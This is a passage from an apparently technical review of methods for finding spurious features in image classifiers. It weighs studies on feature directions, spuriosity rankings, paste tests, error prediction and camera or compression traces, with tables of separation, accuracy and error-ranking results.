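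To test the findings, the researchers sorted nine million photographs from a separate collection, OpenImages, by how much each direction contributed. They selected 100 features and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to label it as that object anyway. For example, the networks labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars.

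These errors are real, but the photographs cannot be used to estimate how often feeders cause them, because the researchers kept only photographs that had fooled at least two networks. The collection is more useful for comparing networks. The separation score in the table is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random test photograph of the object than to a random photograph of the feature alone. A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the separation score after a correction that subtracts the flagged directions' positive contributions from the class score.

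| Network | Training photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Separation score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

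The robust ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage here because it supplied the features and helped to select the photographs. Its large improvement is also partly a result of the method, since the researchers chose photographs with high contributions from these features and the correction removes those contributions. VOLO-D5 and BEiT-L provide better evidence because they played no part in the selection, and features found in the ResNet-50 still affected them. The correction had little effect on their accuracy, but the improvement in their separation scores was also small, at most 0.025.

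Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders and flags, are themselves classes in that collection.

To see how much the internal analysis added, an auditor could sort the same nine million photographs by the "hummingbird" score alone and look at the highest-scoring ones without a hummingbird. If most of those also show feeders, the auditor could have found the error from the outputs alone.

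### Photographs with the object but without the feature

A network that relies on water to recognise otters should do worse on otters on land. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of failure. They took the five units that contributed most to each ImageNet class in a robust ResNet-50, which gave 5,000 class-unit pairs. People judged 630 of these pairs, across 357 classes, to be spurious.

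The researchers ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly they activated the class's spurious units. To score each photograph, they standardised each unit's activation and averaged the results. If a class has two spurious units and a photograph is two standard deviations above the class average on one and average on the other, its score is 1.

They then measured the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs in each class, about 3,570 photographs in each group. Every network was less accurate when the cues were weak, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. This gap varied much more between classes than between networks, and its pattern across classes was similar from one network to another, with an average correlation of 0.69.

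Wang and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same biases from the same data. That is plausible, but all 89 networks were tested on the same ten photographs at each end of a class. If the otters on land were also small or partly hidden, they would be harder for every network to classify, and the gaps would correlate even if none of the networks relied on water. Ranking the photographs by a unit that responds to the animal itself, or matching them for object size and visibility, would help separate these explanations.

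In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was reversed, with accuracy lower when the spurious cue was prominent. For car wheels, average accuracy was 54.2 points lower when the body of a car was prominent. Cars have classes of their own, so the networks probably answered with a type of car. In the five classes with the most strongly reversed gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. Many of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable answers to photographs that have only one accepted label. An auditor who predicts that accuracy will always fall without the cue would be wrong about these classes.

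Retraining gives some support for the finding. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 training photographs in each class with the weakest cues. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap.

The two studies also show that an audit can easily miss a feature. Neuhaus and colleagues compared their directions with the five most important single units for "hummingbird" in the same network. The units responded to similar groups of photographs and missed the feeder, while the five leading directions covered more varied groups and included it.

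Comparing two audits can give a rough estimate of how many harmful features both missed. If one audit confirms 30 harmful features, the other confirms 20, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. Together the audits have found 40, so about 20 remain undetected. This assumes that the audits are independent. If both tend to find the same easy features, the true number is higher.

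### Pasting the suspected object into a photograph

Bird feeders and hummingbirds tend to appear in the same gardens, so even a photograph of a feeder with no hummingbird contains other cues. A copy-and-paste test avoids this problem by adding only the object to an existing photograph. In earlier work, *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* used synthesised images to identify natural objects that might change the network's answer when pasted into a photograph.

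The pasted object has artificial edges and covers part of the scene, so the test needs a control. Suppose pasting a feeder into 200 garden photographs changes the network's answer to "hummingbird" in 50 of them, and pasting a watering can of the same size in the same place does so in 20. Only the difference of 30, or 15% of the photographs, is evidence about feeders in particular.

Testing many objects also produces false discoveries. Suppose an auditor tries 50 objects on 20 photographs each, and every object has the same 10% chance of changing the network's answer on a photograph. About two of the objects will change at least five answers by luck. The auditor should therefore retest the best candidates on new photographs. Any effect that holds up should also be confirmed on unedited photographs, because the edits put objects in positions where they rarely appear in real scenes.

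### Recent methods tested on biases known in advance

Two methods from 2026 look for spurious features with less human judgement. Both were tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the usual training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. A network that relies on the background fails mostly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

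In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start from photographs that the network has misclassified. They describe the activity of a late layer as a combination of ten concepts per class, derived from small patches of photographs. For each error, they use the gradient to change the activity slightly towards the correct answer. If a photograph of a waterbird needs more "sea" to be recognised, the network probably relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds.

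A concept's score is the average of two rates: how often the correction adds the concept when the network misses the class, and how often it removes the concept when the network wrongly predicts the class. If the correction adds "sea" for 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and removes it for 6 of 10 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. The method flags any concept that scores above 0.55.

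Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead study links between concepts in vision transformers. They train a second network to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using sparse features, then calculate from its weights how strongly one feature drives another. A strong link between features that rarely appear together in photographs of the class suggests a spurious connection. The method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which agrees with the findings of Neuhaus and colleagues.

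Chen and colleagues did not measure errors on new photographs for either of these findings. They did show that the network relies on the strongest links. Replacing the ten most strongly linked concepts with their average values lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22% over 50 classes, while doing the same to random concepts did not lower it. But a link the network relies on isn't necessarily harmful. Two matching examples are also little evidence of how many features the method misses. A better test would count how many of the 322 features from the earlier study the method flags, and how many other features it flags.

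Both teams measured errors on Waterbirds after suppressing the suspected concepts. The table shows each network's accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately. The networks differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Before | After suppressing suspected concepts | After suppressing random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitry and colleagues | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
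| Chen and colleagues | 48% | 71% | 22% |

In both cases, the suppressed concepts clearly contributed to the errors, but neither test shows that its method can discover an unknown flaw. Chen and colleagues chose the concepts by comparing training images with water and land backgrounds, so they already knew which cue to remove. Vitry and colleagues did not give their method the background labels, but they used Waterbirds to choose its settings, including the threshold of 0.55.

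They then applied the same settings to CelebA's blond-hair task, where gender is the spurious cue. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. With random concepts it was 45.4%, but that figure varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. The flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender and seemed to show hair length and shape. Suppression gave mixed results on coloured digits.

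The method of Vitry and colleagues also needs errors to find anything, and they note that it works best with many. It can explain failures an auditor has already seen and help correct them, but it is less suited to a network that makes few mistakes on the available photographs.

### Predicting which photographs a network will get wrong

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, came closer to measuring how many errors an audit can predict. They planted a correlation in each of five datasets, for example between a patient's sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They then trained three networks for each dataset. The audited network learned the task from the biased data, a reference network learned the same task from approximately balanced data, and a third learned to recognise the cue, such as the patient's sex.

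For each test image, the researchers mapped which regions each network relied on. The shortcut score was high if the audited network's map resembled the cue network's map in ways that the reference network's map did not explain. The task score was calculated the same way, with the cue and reference networks swapped. An algorithm then described the maps as combinations of eight recurring patterns, to allow for a model having several shortcuts in different places.

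The researchers measured the error rate of each pattern on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. With a random ranking, the top 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. Across the datasets and two network designs, the top 20% contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors. The table shows the results for the vision transformer and for rankings based on a single score.

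| Task (planted cue) | Eight patterns | High shortcut score | Low task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 63.5% | 36.5% | 64.8% |
| Fluid around the lungs (sex) | 57.1% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 48.1% | 29.8% | 46.2% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital) | 43.4% | 17.1% | 55.3% |
| Melanoma (image source) | 40.2% | 20.7% | 44.2% |

On the blond-hair task, the transformer was wrong on about 64 of every 500 images. An inspector who looked at the 100 images ranked riskiest would find about 41 of those errors, compared with about 13 in 100 chosen at random.

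The shortcut score was much less useful. For tumours and melanoma, it did no better than chance, even though the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. They note that signs of the hospital or image source, such as staining and colour, can be spread over the whole image, which makes them hard to locate on a map. The best predictor of errors was usually a low task score, which means that the audited network relied on different regions from a network trained on balanced data.

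The maps may not be necessary. An auditor with a reference network could instead flag the images on which the two networks give different answers. Achara and colleagues did not compare their ranking with this method or with the audited network's own confidence, which is easier to obtain. Their study shows that internal maps can predict errors on new images, but not that they do so better than the networks' outputs.

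The rankings also varied between training runs. Networks trained the same way shared 26% to 53% of the images in their top fifths, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A prediction about a particular photograph may therefore hold for one network but not for another trained the same way.

### Camera and compression traces

Looking at synthesised images will not reveal a spurious feature that people cannot see. Ramos and colleagues had shown that encoders retain traces of cameras and image processing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from and whether it causes errors.

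The researchers suspected that photographs of some subjects tend to have particular settings. In a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether this matters, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training photographs using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of the class's photographs that received it. In the most extreme version, every photograph in a class had the same compression.

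As the correlation became stronger, a linear readout could identify the compression more accurately, and also resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Strong correlations lowered recognition accuracy on the original test photographs but raised it on test photographs with the same artificial correlation as the training set. An ordinary test set from the same source as the training set would therefore have given the flawed networks higher scores.

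The researchers also measured how much processing traces interfere with a network's classifications. They classified each test photograph by finding the photographs with the most similar network features, once when photographs of the correct class shared its compression and once when photographs of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two cases grew with the correlation in the training data. This measures errors directly on photographs the network had not trained on, although the compression was artificial.

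For camera settings, the researchers trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web photographs with different degrees of natural correlation. Stronger correlations again led to more distraction. The results from linear readouts were less conclusive.

### Comparisons across many networks

If an internal measure predicts failure, networks that score badly on it should lose more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of photographs. Stojnić and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They added a linear layer to several existing encoders and trained it to hide JPEG traces while keeping the features close to the originals. They then tested the encoders on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and on sketches.

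Accuracy improved in many cases, and the gains were largest for the encoders that had been most sensitive to traces. DINOv2, which was among the least sensitive, sometimes got worse. We would expect this pattern if the traces were harmful, but it covers only a handful of encoders.

The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 with extra changes to the colour and sharpness of its training images, which made it less sensitive to traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains are harder to attribute to the lower sensitivity, because a network trained on grey and blurred photographs should cope better with sketches anyway.

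Wang and colleagues compared far more networks, but they measured the internals of only one and used those measurements to choose the photographs. Their study shows that one network's units can identify photographs that other networks get wrong, but not that measuring a network's own internals predicts how it will perform. CLIP did better on the low-ranked photographs than its accuracy on the high-ranked ones would suggest, and adversarially trained networks did worse. Both results agree with earlier research on how these networks handle unfamiliar data.

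Lee and colleagues mention another candidate, neighbourhood invariance, which measures how little a network's response changes when its input changes slightly. They say it remained informative on shifted data where other measures failed. An auditor can compute it without knowing which cue is at fault, but it gives little indication of what to fix.

A convincing study would measure the same internal property in many networks and test whether it predicts accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary accuracy does. Without this comparison, the property may seem predictive only because better networks do better on every measure. Ordinary accuracy does not fully explain separation scores, however. In the table from Neuhaus and colleagues, VOLO-D5 and the second ConvNeXt-L have almost the same accuracy but separation scores of 0.882 and 0.910.

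### Where internal findings have failed to predict errors

Removing position information helped DINOv3 match photographs but made little difference to DINOv2, so a pattern that is easy to measure may still have little effect.

Some attempts to confirm spurious features have failed. Neuhaus and colleagues report that earlier studies added noise to the image regions corresponding to supposedly spurious features and to features of the object itself, and found no significant difference in the effect on classification. Some features may have been mislabelled. The test may also be at fault, since noise makes a photograph unnatural wherever it is added. Using photographs that contain the cue but not the object avoids this problem.

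A further weakness of sparse autoencoder features is that they depend on the data used to find them. Lee and colleagues summarise several studies of language models in which sparse features helped to detect spurious correlations when data were scarce or corrupted and the cue was simple, but often failed on data unlike the training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text from the same model.

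These results do not come from image networks, but the same failure could easily occur in them. An autoencoder trained on images from one hospital has no examples from which to learn a separate feature for a label that only another hospital prints on its X-rays. The auditor could train a second autoencoder on images from the new source and check whether the suspected feature reappears and still predicts the same errors.
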